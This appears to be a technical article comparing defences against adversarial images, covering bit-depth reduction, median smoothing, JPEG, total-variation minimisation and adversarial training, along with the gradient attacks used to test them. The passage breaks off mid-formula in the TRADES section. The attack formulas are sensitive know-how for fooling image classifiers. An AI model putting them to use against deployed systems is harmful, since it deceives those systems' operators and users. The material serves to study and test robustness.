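# Comparing defences against adversarial images: input transformations, denoisers and adversarial training under the same attacks

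## What a defence comparison measures

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Small deliberate changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a neural-network classifier assign the wrong label. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Since Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks, researchers have proposed many defences. Some alter the image before it reaches the classifier, by reducing the number of colour levels, smoothing neighbouring pixels, compressing the image as a JPEG, rebuilding it from a random subset of its pixels, or passing it through a second network trained to clean it. Adversarial training instead changes the classifier, by training it on adversarial examples.

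A defence comparison runs several defences against the same attacks and reports the clean accuracy and robust accuracy of each. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly under a stated attack of a stated strength.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed this for defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image they tried. Adversarial examples still existed, but distillation had made the gradient that most older attacks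 followed so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero.

### Adversarial examples and their budgets

Write $g(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to image $x$. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, define an untargeted adversarial example as an image $x'$ with

$$g(x') \neq g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(x, x') \le \epsilon .$$

The starting images are ones that the classifier labels correctly, so any new label is wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label $t$, and the condition becomes $g(x') = t$. $\Delta$ measures the distance between the original image and the altered image $x'$, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed.

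Nearly all comparisons measure distance with one of three norms of the difference $z = x' - x$:

- $L_\infty$, or $\max_i |z_i|$, is the largest change to any single value. The attacker may alter the whole picture, as if laying a faint film of noise over it, but no value may move by more than $\epsilon$.
- $L_2$, or $\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$, is ordinary Euclidean distance. The attacker has a total amount of change and may spread it thinly or pile it up in one place.
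- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ. The attacker may touch only a few but can give them any colour, which leaves specks on an otherwise untouched image.

The relative size of two changes to a picture can depend heavily on which of these measures is used. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 values in one picture by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of 1.74, and turning one black pixel white gives 1.73. The corresponding $L_\infty$ distances are 0.03 and 1, and the $L_0$ distances are 1,024 pixels and one pixel.

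Papers give perturbation budgets on either the 0–255 scale or the 0–1 scale, and a budget of 8 on the first is about 0.031 on the second. For $L_0$, Carlini and Wagner count a changed pixel once, even if all three of its colour channels change, whereas some earlier work counts each changed channel.

The norms approximate what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that none of them measures this perfectly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified using $L_\infty$ because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Most perturbation budgets in use are larger. Resistance to attacks in one norm does not guarantee resistance in another. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) found that networks behaved differently under $L_0$ and $L_\infty$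 attacks, and concluded that $L_\infty$ results alone may not be enough to judge a network.

Whether an attack has a target, and which one, also matters a good deal. On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$ attack changed 48 pixels on average when any wrong label counted as success, 410 for a randomly chosen target and 5,200 for the class the network rated least likely. A comparison that uses targeted attacks therefore has to state how the targets are chosen. Xu and colleagues use both the next class in numerical order and the least likely class.

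### The standard attacks

Most of these attacks use the loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ moves away from the correct label $y$. Its gradient with respect to the image $x$, $\nabla_x J$, gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who began with a linear model. If the output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. With thousands of inputs, many invisible changes add up to a large one. FGSM treats a neural network as if it were linear near $x$ and takes a single step:

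$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

The basic iterative method (BIM), due to Kurakin and colleagues, repeats this with a smaller step $\alpha$. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write it as

$$x'_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x'_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x'_i, y))\}, \qquad x'_0 = x,$$

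where the clipping returns every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the legal range of pixel values. The repetition is worth having. Against an MNIST network (MNIST is a set of handwritten digits), with the same largest change per pixel, Xu and colleagues recorded a 46% success rate for FGSM and 91% for BIM.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form most comparisons use, is BIM from a random starting point inside the budget, often with several restarts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat all of these methods as attempts to solve one problem, $\max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. FGSM is a one-step attempt. They started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images per dataset, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured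 that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This is a reasonable basis for making PGD the default, but it gives little assurance about a defence that leaves the attacker without a usable gradient, as several input transformations do.

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, usually in $L_2$, and has no target. For two classes separated by the sign of a score $f$, each step is

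$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i),$$

which would land exactly on the boundary if $f$ were linear. With more classes the algorithm heads for the nearest boundary. It repeats until the label changes, and in practice then goes about 2% further to be safely across.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), is a targeted $L_0$ attack. It gives every pixel a score. In the single-pixel version that *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, sets out, the score is

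$$S_i = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Bigl|\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\Bigr|,$$

where $f_j$ is the network's output for class $j$, and the score is zero if raising the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. The attack makes a large change to the best pixel, recomputes the scores and goes on until it reaches the target or a cap on altered pixels. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives the original result as 97% success after changing 4.02% of the input features. The usual implementation scores pairs of pixels, which on ImageNet would mean about $2^{36}$ operations per step, so ImageNet tables tend to have a blank where JSMA should be.

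Carlini and Wagner's attacks come in three versions. All of them use the logits $Z(x)$, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The $L_2$ version solves

$$\min_w \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Bigl(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Bigr), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1).$$

The $\tanh$ keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The second term falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and $\kappa$ sets the margin to aim for. A binary search finds a small $c$ that still produces the target label. The $L_0$ version runs the $L_2$ attack, freezes the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails. For $L_\infty$, penalising only the largest change makes the optimiser alternate between pixels, so the attack penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$ and lowers $\tau$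 by a tenth each time it succeeds.

These attacks are thorough but slow. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues needed 0.02 seconds per image for FGSM and 367 seconds for the $L_0$ attack targeting the next class.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows both the model and the defence, while a grey-box attacker knows only the model. A black-box attacker has the parameters of neither, and either works from the classifier's outputs or attacks a substitute model, since adversarial examples for one network often fool others.

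A white-box attack does not necessarily take the defence into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a static adversary, who uses existing methods without tailoring them to any defence, from an adaptive adversary, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. It classes both as white-box attackers. For example, an attacker can have every parameter of a classifier and still run an attack that ignores the smoothing filter in front of it.

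Reducing an image to pure black and white often helps against a static attack, because a pixel near black stays black after a small change. But Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew of this filter could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, so that a person sees plain grey and the filter produces whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. For this reason they did not propose a single filter as a defence by itself. Other transformations have no useful gradient or behave randomly, so adaptive attacks on them need extra tools, chiefly BPDA (which uses a differentiable substitute on the backward pass) and EOT (which averages gradients over random draws).

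Papers use different labels for what the attacker knows. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the model's architecture and parameters but does not know which transformation the defender applies. In one experiment, the attacker also has access to the network that was retrained on transformed images, but still does not know the transformation, and the text at one point calls the setting white-box. Xu and colleagues describe almost the same attacker as using "white-box attack techniques". It is safest to ignore the label and check what the attacker had access to when computing the gradient.

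The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters most when a table includes adversarial training. An adversarially trained network has no separate component to hide, so an attacker with the model has the whole defence. Under grey-box rules, an attacker facing an input transformation has the model but doesn't know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this favours their own defences.

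### The usual table and the choices behind it

Most comparisons report robust accuracy in a table with defences as rows and attacks as columns. Here is part of Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, in per cent. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and non-local means averages similar patches from a wider area.

| Defence | FGSM ($L_\infty$) | BIM ($L_\infty$) | DeepFool ($L_2$) | Carlini–Wagner $L_2$, next class | Carlini–Wagner $L_0$, next class | Mean of all 11 attacks | Clean |
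|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 94.84 |
| 4-bit colour | 21 | 29 | 72 | 84 | 7 | 44.82 | 93.11 |
| Median smoothing, 2×2 | 38 | 56 | 83 | 87 | 88 | 77.27 | 89.29 |
| Non-local means | 27 | 46 | 76 | 84 | 11 | 53.00 | 91.18 |

In the table, median smoothing appears to be clearly the best defence, though it lowers clean accuracy by five and a half points. These results depend on the model, the data, the settings, the attacker's knowledge, the budget and how the results are summarised, none of which is shown in the table's cells.

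Changing the dataset alone can reverse the ranking of defences. On MNIST, reduction to one bit does better than the better of two median filters, averaging 62.70% against 55.30%, probably because the digits are already nearly black and white. The model also affects the results, and the rows in a comparison do not always use the same one. Guo and colleagues compared their transformations on a ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained network of the Inception family, whose clean accuracy was at least ten percentage points higher.

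The result of a comparison depends on the settings of both the defence and the attack. Moving from 4-bit to 5-bit colour on CIFAR-10 lowers the average from 44.82% to 20.55%, a bigger drop than many published gaps between rival defences. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 values of $c$ when they tuned their attack, while Guo and colleagues ran 100 steps at one fixed value and then scaled up the perturbation. The literature calls both the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), even clipping the result to valid pixel values is optional for FGSM in CleverHans, a widely used attack library.

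Xu and colleagues used 100 images per dataset because the slow attacks take minutes per image. The undefended model had classified all of these images correctly, so a table entry of 84% would be lower as a share of the full test set. With 100 images, a figure near 80% also has a sampling error of about eight points either way. The clean column, however, covers the whole test set for CIFAR-10.

Attack success rate and robust accuracy do not always add up to 100%, because a targeted attack can cause an error without reaching its target class. When JSMA targeted the least likely class on MNIST, the undefended classifier assigned that class to 48% of images, the correct class to 40%, and another wrong class to the remaining 12%.

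Every cell above comes from a static attack, computed without knowledge of the squeezing. The budgets also differ between columns. FGSM moved pixels by up to 0.016 and BIM by up to 0.008. FGSM is the weaker method and does less damage to the undefended network, yet all three defences score worse against it, probably because its budget is twice as large. In Guo and colleagues' iterative attack, I-FGSM, $\epsilon$ is the size of each step, not the total, so ten steps can move a pixel ten times as far as a reader used to BIM would expect. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks have no fixed budget by default. They search for the smallest change that works, so their natural result is a distance, which an author has to convert into an accuracy.

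Finally, the result depends on how the scores are summarised. The table's average gives equal weight to eleven attacks, four of which are $L_0$ attacks that produce the kind of isolated specks a median filter removes. Median smoothing leads non-local means by 24 points in the full average, but by under five points without those four attacks. If an image counted only when every attack failed on it, median smoothing could score at most 38%, its score against FGSM.

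## Setting up the input transformations

An input transformation takes an image and returns another of the same size, with pixel values on the same scale. If $T$ is the transformation and $g$ the classifier, the defended system gives image $x$ the label $g(T(x))$. The classifier needs no change, so these defences are easy to add to a comparison. Each has at least one setting that controls how much of the attacker's change, and how much of the picture, it removes.

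The transformation has to act on ordinary pixel values, because the formulas below are written for a range of 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. Many networks subtract an average from the image and rescale it before the first layer, so the transformation has to come before that step.

A comparison also has to specify whether the classifier was trained on transformed images. Xu and colleagues put their filters in front of networks trained on normal images. Guo and colleagues tried this too, then trained new ResNet-50 networks on transformed images, which made every transformation much more effective. They suspected that one of their defences, which averages predictions over random crops, had done well before retraining partly because the original network had already been trained on random crops. So a transformation lowers accuracy partly because the network wasn't trained on transformed images, and retraining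 can recover that part of the loss.

### Bit-depth reduction

An ordinary digital image has 256 levels in each colour channel, which takes 8 bits. Reducing it to $i$ bits leaves $2^i$ levels. For a pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues compute

$$T(v) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\bigl(v\,(2^i-1)\bigr)}{2^i-1}.$$

At 3 bits the multiplier is 7, so the eight permitted values are 0, 0.143, 0.286, 0.429 and so on up to 1. Suppose an attacker raises pixels by 0.031.

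- A pixel at 0.40 becomes 2.80 after multiplication, rounds to 3 and comes out at 0.429. The attacked pixel, at 0.431, becomes 3.02, rounds to 3 and also comes out at 0.429. The change has vanished.
- A pixel at 0.34 becomes 2.38, rounds to 2 and comes out at 0.286. The attacked pixel, at 0.371, becomes 2.60, rounds to 3 and comes out at 0.429. The change has grown from 0.031 to 0.143.

The outcome depends on how close the pixel is to a halfway point between two levels. If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 0.031 at 3 bits carries about 22% of them across a halfway point, and each of those moves by a full level. The average change over the image is therefore still 0.031, and the $L_2$ distance more than doubles, so any benefit has to come from breaking up the attacker's pattern.

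With more bits, the same shift moves more pixels across a rounding threshold, just under half at 4 bits and 96% at 5 bits. For a shift of 0.008, the size of Xu and colleagues' BIM attack on CIFAR-10, the shares are 12% and 25%. This fits the sharp fall in robust accuracy they recorded between 4-bit and 5-bit colour.

Pixel values in real images are not spread evenly. In MNIST, nearly all of them are close to black or white. Xu and colleagues note that even a shift of 0.30 does not change the output of a 1-bit reduction for pixels that start below 0.20 or above 0.80. Photographs have no such gap between dark and light values. They may have a large area of nearly uniform colour, such as a clear sky, just below the halfway point between two levels, and a faint attack can then move the whole area by one level.

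The main setting in bit-depth reduction is the number of bits per channel. Three bits allow 512 colours, four allow 4,096 and five allow 32,768. Xu and colleagues found 4-bit colour images hard to tell from the originals and saw visible loss below 4 bits. They used 1 bit for MNIST and 4 or 5 for colour photographs, while Guo and colleagues used 3 bits on ImageNet.

Rounding down instead of to the nearest level would reverse both results above. The pixel at 0.40 would jump from 0.286 to 0.429 under attack, and the pixel at 0.34 would stay at 0.286. Rounding down would also darken the image by about half a level on average, and at 1 bit it would turn every pixel black except those that are pure white.

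### Median smoothing and non-local means

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window, usually in each colour channel separately. The window size is the main setting. Take this 3×3 patch:

$$\begin{matrix}0.40 & 0.42 & 0.41\\ 0.43 & 0.41 & 0.42\\ 0.40 & 0.44 & 0.42\end{matrix}$$

In order, the values are 0.40, 0.40, 0.41, 0.41, 0.42, 0.42, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44. The fifth of the nine is 0.42, so the centre pixel comes out at 0.42. Three attacks on the patch give different results:

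- The attacker turns the centre pixel white. One of the 0.41s leaves the list and a 1.00 joins the end of it. The fifth value is still 0.42, and the change has disappeared completely.
- The attacker raises all nine pixels by 0.031. The order stays the same and the fifth value is now 0.451, so the whole change survives.
- The attacker raises the centre and the corners by 0.031 and lowers the other four pixels by the same amount. The fifth value is 0.431, and about a third of the change is left.

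Brightening the whole picture slightly passes through the filter, but it is a weak attack. An attacker can instead change all the pixels in a smaller area in the same direction, which also passes through the filter if the area is wider than the window.

On a flat area, a 3×3 median filter removes up to four altered pixels per window. A 2×2 window has no single middle value, so Xu and colleagues take the larger of the two middle values. On a flat grey area, their filter therefore removes two blackened pixels from a window, but two whitened pixels make the output white. Software that averages the two middle values would produce a different image from the same "2×2 median". Their filter also replaces the lower-right pixel of each window, which shifts the picture by half a pixel.

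Part of the window falls outside the image at the border. Xu and colleagues fill the gap by mirroring the image along its edge. Filling it with zeros instead would make five of the nine values in a corner window black, so the median would be black too. With a 3×3 window, border pixels make up 12% of a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image but under 2% of a 224×224 ImageNet image, so the padding rule matters more on CIFAR-10.

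Non-local means draws on a larger area. For each pixel $p$ it takes the small patch $P_p$ around it, compares that patch with others in a search window, and averages the pixels at their centres, giving more weight to better matches. In its standard form the output is

$$T(x)_p = \frac{\sum_q w_{pq}\,x_q}{\sum_q w_{pq}}, \qquad w_{pq} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|P_p - P_q\|_2^2}{h^2}\right),$$

where $q$ runs over the search window and $h$ is the filter strength. Xu and colleagues describe each filter by three numbers, so "11-3-4" means an 11×11 search window, 3×3 patches and a strength of 4. They used the fast version in OpenCV, an image-processing library, which separates lightness from colour, smooths each and converts the result back to red, green and blue.

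Averaging similar patches cancels noise that differs from patch to patch, and it blurs edges less than averaging neighbours would. A uniform shift also remains, because it changes every patch equally and leaves the weights unchanged. Isolated specks tend to remain too, because every patch that contains a white speck matches the rest of the image poorly, so the speck's own value dominates the average. This is probably why Xu and colleagues found that non-local means did much worse than median smoothing against their $L_0$ attacks. They did not use it on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

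### JPEG compression

As a defence, JPEG compression means saving the image as a JPEG and opening it again before classification. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, set out the steps. The encoder first converts the colours, separating brightness from colour information, and cuts the image into 8×8 blocks. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. With $f_{ab}$ for the pixel values in the block, the coefficient of pattern $(u,v)$ is

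$$F_{uv} = \tfrac14\,C_u C_v \sum_{a=0}^{7}\sum_{b=0}^{7} f_{ab}\cos\frac{(2a+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2b+1)v\pi}{16},$$

where $C_0 = 1/\sqrt2$ and every other $C$ is 1.

The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size $Q_{uv}$ from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. It then packs these numbers into a small file without losing any information. The decoder multiplies each number by the same step size and reverses the transform. Apart from the colour handling, only the rounding damages the image and the attack. The table has larger steps for finer patterns because people notice errors in them less.

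The JPEG quality factor scales the quantization table. In the common libjpeg encoder, quality 50 uses the standard table unchanged, with a brightness step of 16 for the flat tone and 99 for the finest pattern. Quality 75 halves the steps, and quality 10 multiplies them by five. Other encoders may number quality differently, so the encoder is worth reporting along with the quality factor.

Suppose an attack moves a coefficient from 18 to 23.

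| Step | 18 becomes | 23 becomes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (quality 50) | 1.13 → 1 → 16 | 1.44 → 1 → 16 | 0 |
| 8 (quality 75) | 2.25 → 2 → 16 | 2.88 → 3 → 24 | 8 |

The change disappears at quality 50 but grows from 5 to 8 at quality 75. This is the same rounding effect as in bit-depth reduction, applied to patterns instead of pixels. A uniform shift again survives, because raising a whole block by 8 levels moves the flat-tone coefficient by 64, which is exactly four steps at quality 50.

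JPEG quality 75 became the usual choice after *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested it, and Guo and colleagues used it too. Dziugaite and colleagues reasoned that photographs in datasets such as ImageNet have already been through JPEG compression, that an attack pushes an image away from the set of possible JPEGs, and that compressing it again might bring it back. As a check, they took the changes JPEG had made to each image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. This did not restore the labels, so the benefit of JPEG does not come simply from disturbing the image by that amount. The benefit faded quickly as the attack grew stronger, and they concluded that JPEG alone was not a solution.

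Aydemir and colleagues controlled the amount of distortion instead of the quality factor. They adjusted the compression for each image until its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of closeness to the uncompressed version, reached 23, 25, 28 or 31 decibels. The typical error is about 18 levels per pixel at 23 decibels and 7 at 31. A fixed quality factor distorts a detailed picture more than a plain one, so the two approaches treat images differently. They also tested JPEG2000, a later format without 8×8 blocks, because they expected JPEG's block edges, which fall in the same places in every image, to harm classification. A table row labelled "JPEG" should include JPEG2000 results only with a note.

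### Total-variation minimisation

Total-variation minimisation discards part of the image at random and rebuilds the whole from what remains. Guo and colleagues draw a 0 or 1 for every position and colour channel, so a pixel may keep its red value and lose its green one. Let $X$ be the array of draws, with 1 marking the values to keep. The output is the image $z$ that solves

$$\min_z \;\|X \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z),$$

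where $\odot$ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. The first term is small when $z$ matches the input at the kept positions. The second penalises total variation, the amount of fine-scale change in the image:

$$\mathrm{TV}(z) = \sum_k \Bigl[\sum_i \|z_{i,:,k} - z_{i-1,:,k}\|_2 + \sum_j \|z_{:,j,k} - z_{:,j-1,k}\|_2\Bigr].$$

For each colour channel $k$, this adds up the distances between adjacent rows of pixels and between adjacent columns.

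Guo and colleagues write that a value is kept where $X = 1$, but their printed objective has $1 - X$ in place of $X$, which would match the input only at the discarded positions. The version above follows their text. They drop values with probability 0.5, so both readings keep half the image on average and the error makes no practical difference, though it would at any other probability.

To see what the random dropping contributes, suppose an attacker raises one value by $d$ in an otherwise flat image, away from the edges. The speck differs from its neighbours on four sides, so it adds $4d$ to the total variation and, at Guo and colleagues' penalty of $\lambda = 0.03$, $0.12d$ to the objective. If the draw has dropped that value, flattening the speck does not increase the first term, so the solver flattens it. If the draw has kept it, flattening would add $d$ to the first term and remove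 only $0.12d$ from the second, so the speck stays. The defence therefore removes an isolated speck about half the time, and a different draw gives a different image. In a real photograph the first term is rarely zero, and small deviations from the input then increase it by less, so the penalty also smooths some of the values that the draw kept. A uniform shift leaves the total variation unchanged, so the defence does not remove it.

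Raising the penalty $\lambda$ gives a smoother picture, and dropping more values leaves the solver fewer from which to reconstruct the image. Guo and colleagues kept both settings fixed in all their experiments. They solved the problem with the split Bregman method, which represents the differences between neighbouring pixels as separate variables and alternates between updating the image and shrinking those differences. The objective is convex, so any suitable solver reaches the same minimum value if it runs for long enough, but one that stops early returns a different image.

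Because the output is random, accuracy measured with one draw per image will change a little between runs. Averaging the classifier's predictions over several reconstructions reduces this variation, but it also changes the defence. Guo and colleagues averaged over ten reconstructions per image in an experiment that combined several defences. Anyone comparing defences should state how many draws they use and whether they apply the same draws to adversarial and clean images.

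### The cost in clean accuracy

Xu and colleagues give the clearest figures for bit depth and smoothing, all without retraining. The table below adds a second measure from their work on detecting attacks. For each image, they summed the absolute differences between the classifier's class probabilities with and without a filter. The sum is 0 if nothing changes and approaches 2 if all the confidence moves to another class. They set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of clean images exceeded it. The threshold is therefore a rough gauge of how much a filter disturbs the worst-affected clean images, including at settings for which they gave no accuracy.

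| Setting | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 threshold | ImageNet clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84 | – | 69.70 | – |
| 5-bit colour | 94.55 | 0.33 | 69.40 | 0.35 |
| 4-bit colour | 93.11 | 0.79 | 68.00 | 0.80 |
| 3-bit colour | – | 1.78 | – | 1.44 |
| Median, 2×2 | 89.29 | 1.13 | 65.40 | 1.15 |
| Median, 3×3 | – | 1.94 | 62.10 | 1.66 |
| Non-local means, 11-3-2 | – | 0.28 | – | 0.71 |
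| Non-local means, 11-3-4 | 91.18 | 0.75 | 65.40 | 1.04 |

On CIFAR-10, 4-bit colour lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and the 2×2 median lowers it by 5.6. The thresholds suggest that 3-bit colour and a 3×3 median are much worse. With either, roughly one clean image in twenty has almost all of its confidence moved to other classes. This is not surprising for the median, since a 3×3 window covers nearly a tenth of the width of a 32×32 image. Each threshold is based on only a few hundred clean images, so small differences between them mean little.

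On MNIST, by contrast, every setting lowers clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point, from 99.43% to 99.33% with 1-bit reduction, 99.28% with a 2×2 median filter and 98.95% with a 3×3 median filter.

The undefended and defended accuracies on ImageNet have to come from the same images. Xu and colleagues report 69.70% for the undefended network alongside the filter results, but 68.36% in their summary of the models. The figures alongside the filter results are all whole tenths of a per cent, which would fit a sample of 1,000 images. The drop in accuracy from 4-bit colour is 1.7 points when measured against 69.70%, but would appear to be less than 0.4 points against 68.36%.

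Published figures for clean accuracy after JPEG compression are hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 58% for their undefended network and several accuracies for attacked images after compression, but none for clean images after compression. They do show that compression alone lowered the average probability that the network gave to its original label, with the most confident predictions changing least. Aydemir and colleagues report only attacked images, and Guo and colleagues show the clean result as a point on a graph. Xu and colleagues complain that earlier tests by Kurakin and colleagues, which went down to quality 10, also left out clean accuracy. Anyone who includes JPEG in a comparison will probably have to measure its effect on clean accuracy themselves. Compression may lower clean accuracy even if the photographs were already JPEGs, because resizing and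 cropping shift the picture relative to the original 8×8 grid, so a second compression rounds different numbers.

On the available evidence, total-variation minimisation reduces accuracy on clean images more than the other defences here. Guo and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 66.29% on clean ImageNet images after total-variation minimisation, against about 76% for the ordinary network on untouched images. They lost these ten points despite training the network on images transformed in the same way. This loss is not directly comparable with Xu and colleagues' 1.7-point loss for 4-bit colour, because the networks and training procedures differed.

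### Toolbox defaults

Many comparisons take their defences from a software library, whose default settings often differ from those in the papers. The defaults below come from the reference page for the *art.defences.preprocessor* module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library of attacks and defences.

| Transformation | Settings in the papers | Toolbox default | Also applied in training by default |
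|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 1 bit (MNIST); 3, 4 or 5 bits (colour) | 8 bits | No |
| Median smoothing | 2×2 or 3×3 | 3×3 | No |
| Non-local means | 11-3-4 and similar | Not included | – |
| JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Yes |
| Total-variation minimisation | Drop 0.5, penalty 0.03, split Bregman | Probability 0.3, penalty 0.5, L-BFGS-B, 10 iterations | No |

The default bit depth of 8 is the most serious problem. An ordinary image already has 8 bits per channel, so reducing it to 8 bits does nothing. The reduction changes only attacked images with values between the 256 levels, and Xu and colleagues had already rounded theirs to 8 bits to make them valid images. A comparison that kept the default would therefore label an undefended classifier "feature squeezing". The toolbox also uses that name only for bit-depth reduction and calls median smoothing "spatial smoothing", whereas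 Xu and colleagues use "feature squeezing" for both.

The default window for median smoothing is the larger of the two that Xu and colleagues tried. In their ImageNet results, it lowers clean accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the 2×2 window. The 2×2 window also did better on average under attack on both colour datasets, but advertorch, another library of attacks and defences, can't apply it because its median filter accepts only odd window sizes.

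The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets JPEG quality to 50 by default, while Advertorch sets it to 75. Quality 50 uses quantization steps twice as large, so it removes more small changes and more of the picture. Two comparisons that both used "JPEG with default settings" may therefore have tested different defences. JPEG is also the only one of these transformations that the toolbox applies during training by default. This does not affect a classifier that is already trained. But if the user trains the classifier through the toolbox, only the JPEG defence gets a network adapted to its transformation, an advantage that Guo and colleagues found to be large.

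For total-variation minimisation, the probability, the penalty and the solver all differ. If both programs scale the objective in the same way, a penalty of 0.5 is about seventeen times as heavy as 0.03 and should give a much smoother image. The toolbox's solver stops after at most ten iterations, possibly before it has reached the minimum. The toolbox's documentation describes 0.3 only as the probability of a Bernoulli distribution, so it is unclear whether this is the chance of keeping a value or of dropping it. At 0.3, unlike at 0.5, this determines whether the solver works from 30% or 70% of the image, so a user has to check the code before reporting the setting.

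## Setting up the adversarially trained model

Adversarial training has its settings in the training run rather than in a filter. Whoever trains the model chooses the attack that generates the examples, the maximum size of its changes, the network and the amount of training data. A downloaded model comes with these choices already made, and together they can change its robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

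### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker could cause inside the set $S$ of allowed perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. In their CIFAR-10 recipe the attack is PGD with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and one training step goes as follows:

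1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random amount between −8 and 8 to every colour value.
2. With the weights frozen, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Move every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to within 8 levels of the original and to the legal range.
3. Repeat the second step until there have been seven moves. They add up to 14 levels, so a value can cross most of its 16-level range wherever it started.
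4. Compute the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and update the weights once to lower it.

The model's weights change slightly after each batch, so the attack has to start from scratch on the next one. Each image also gets a new random starting point every time it is used in training, which is why Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several restarts per batch.

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, but neither condition holds here. In the experiments in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

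The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, though these networks could learn to classify clean images. For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet with layers ten times the usual width. It reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

### TRADES

The best-known variant comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into two parts: the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. TRADES gives each part its own term. For two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a score $f$ whose sign is the prediction, the objective is

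$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\phi\bigl(f(x)\,y\bigr) + \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \phi\bigl(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\bigr)\Bigr],$$

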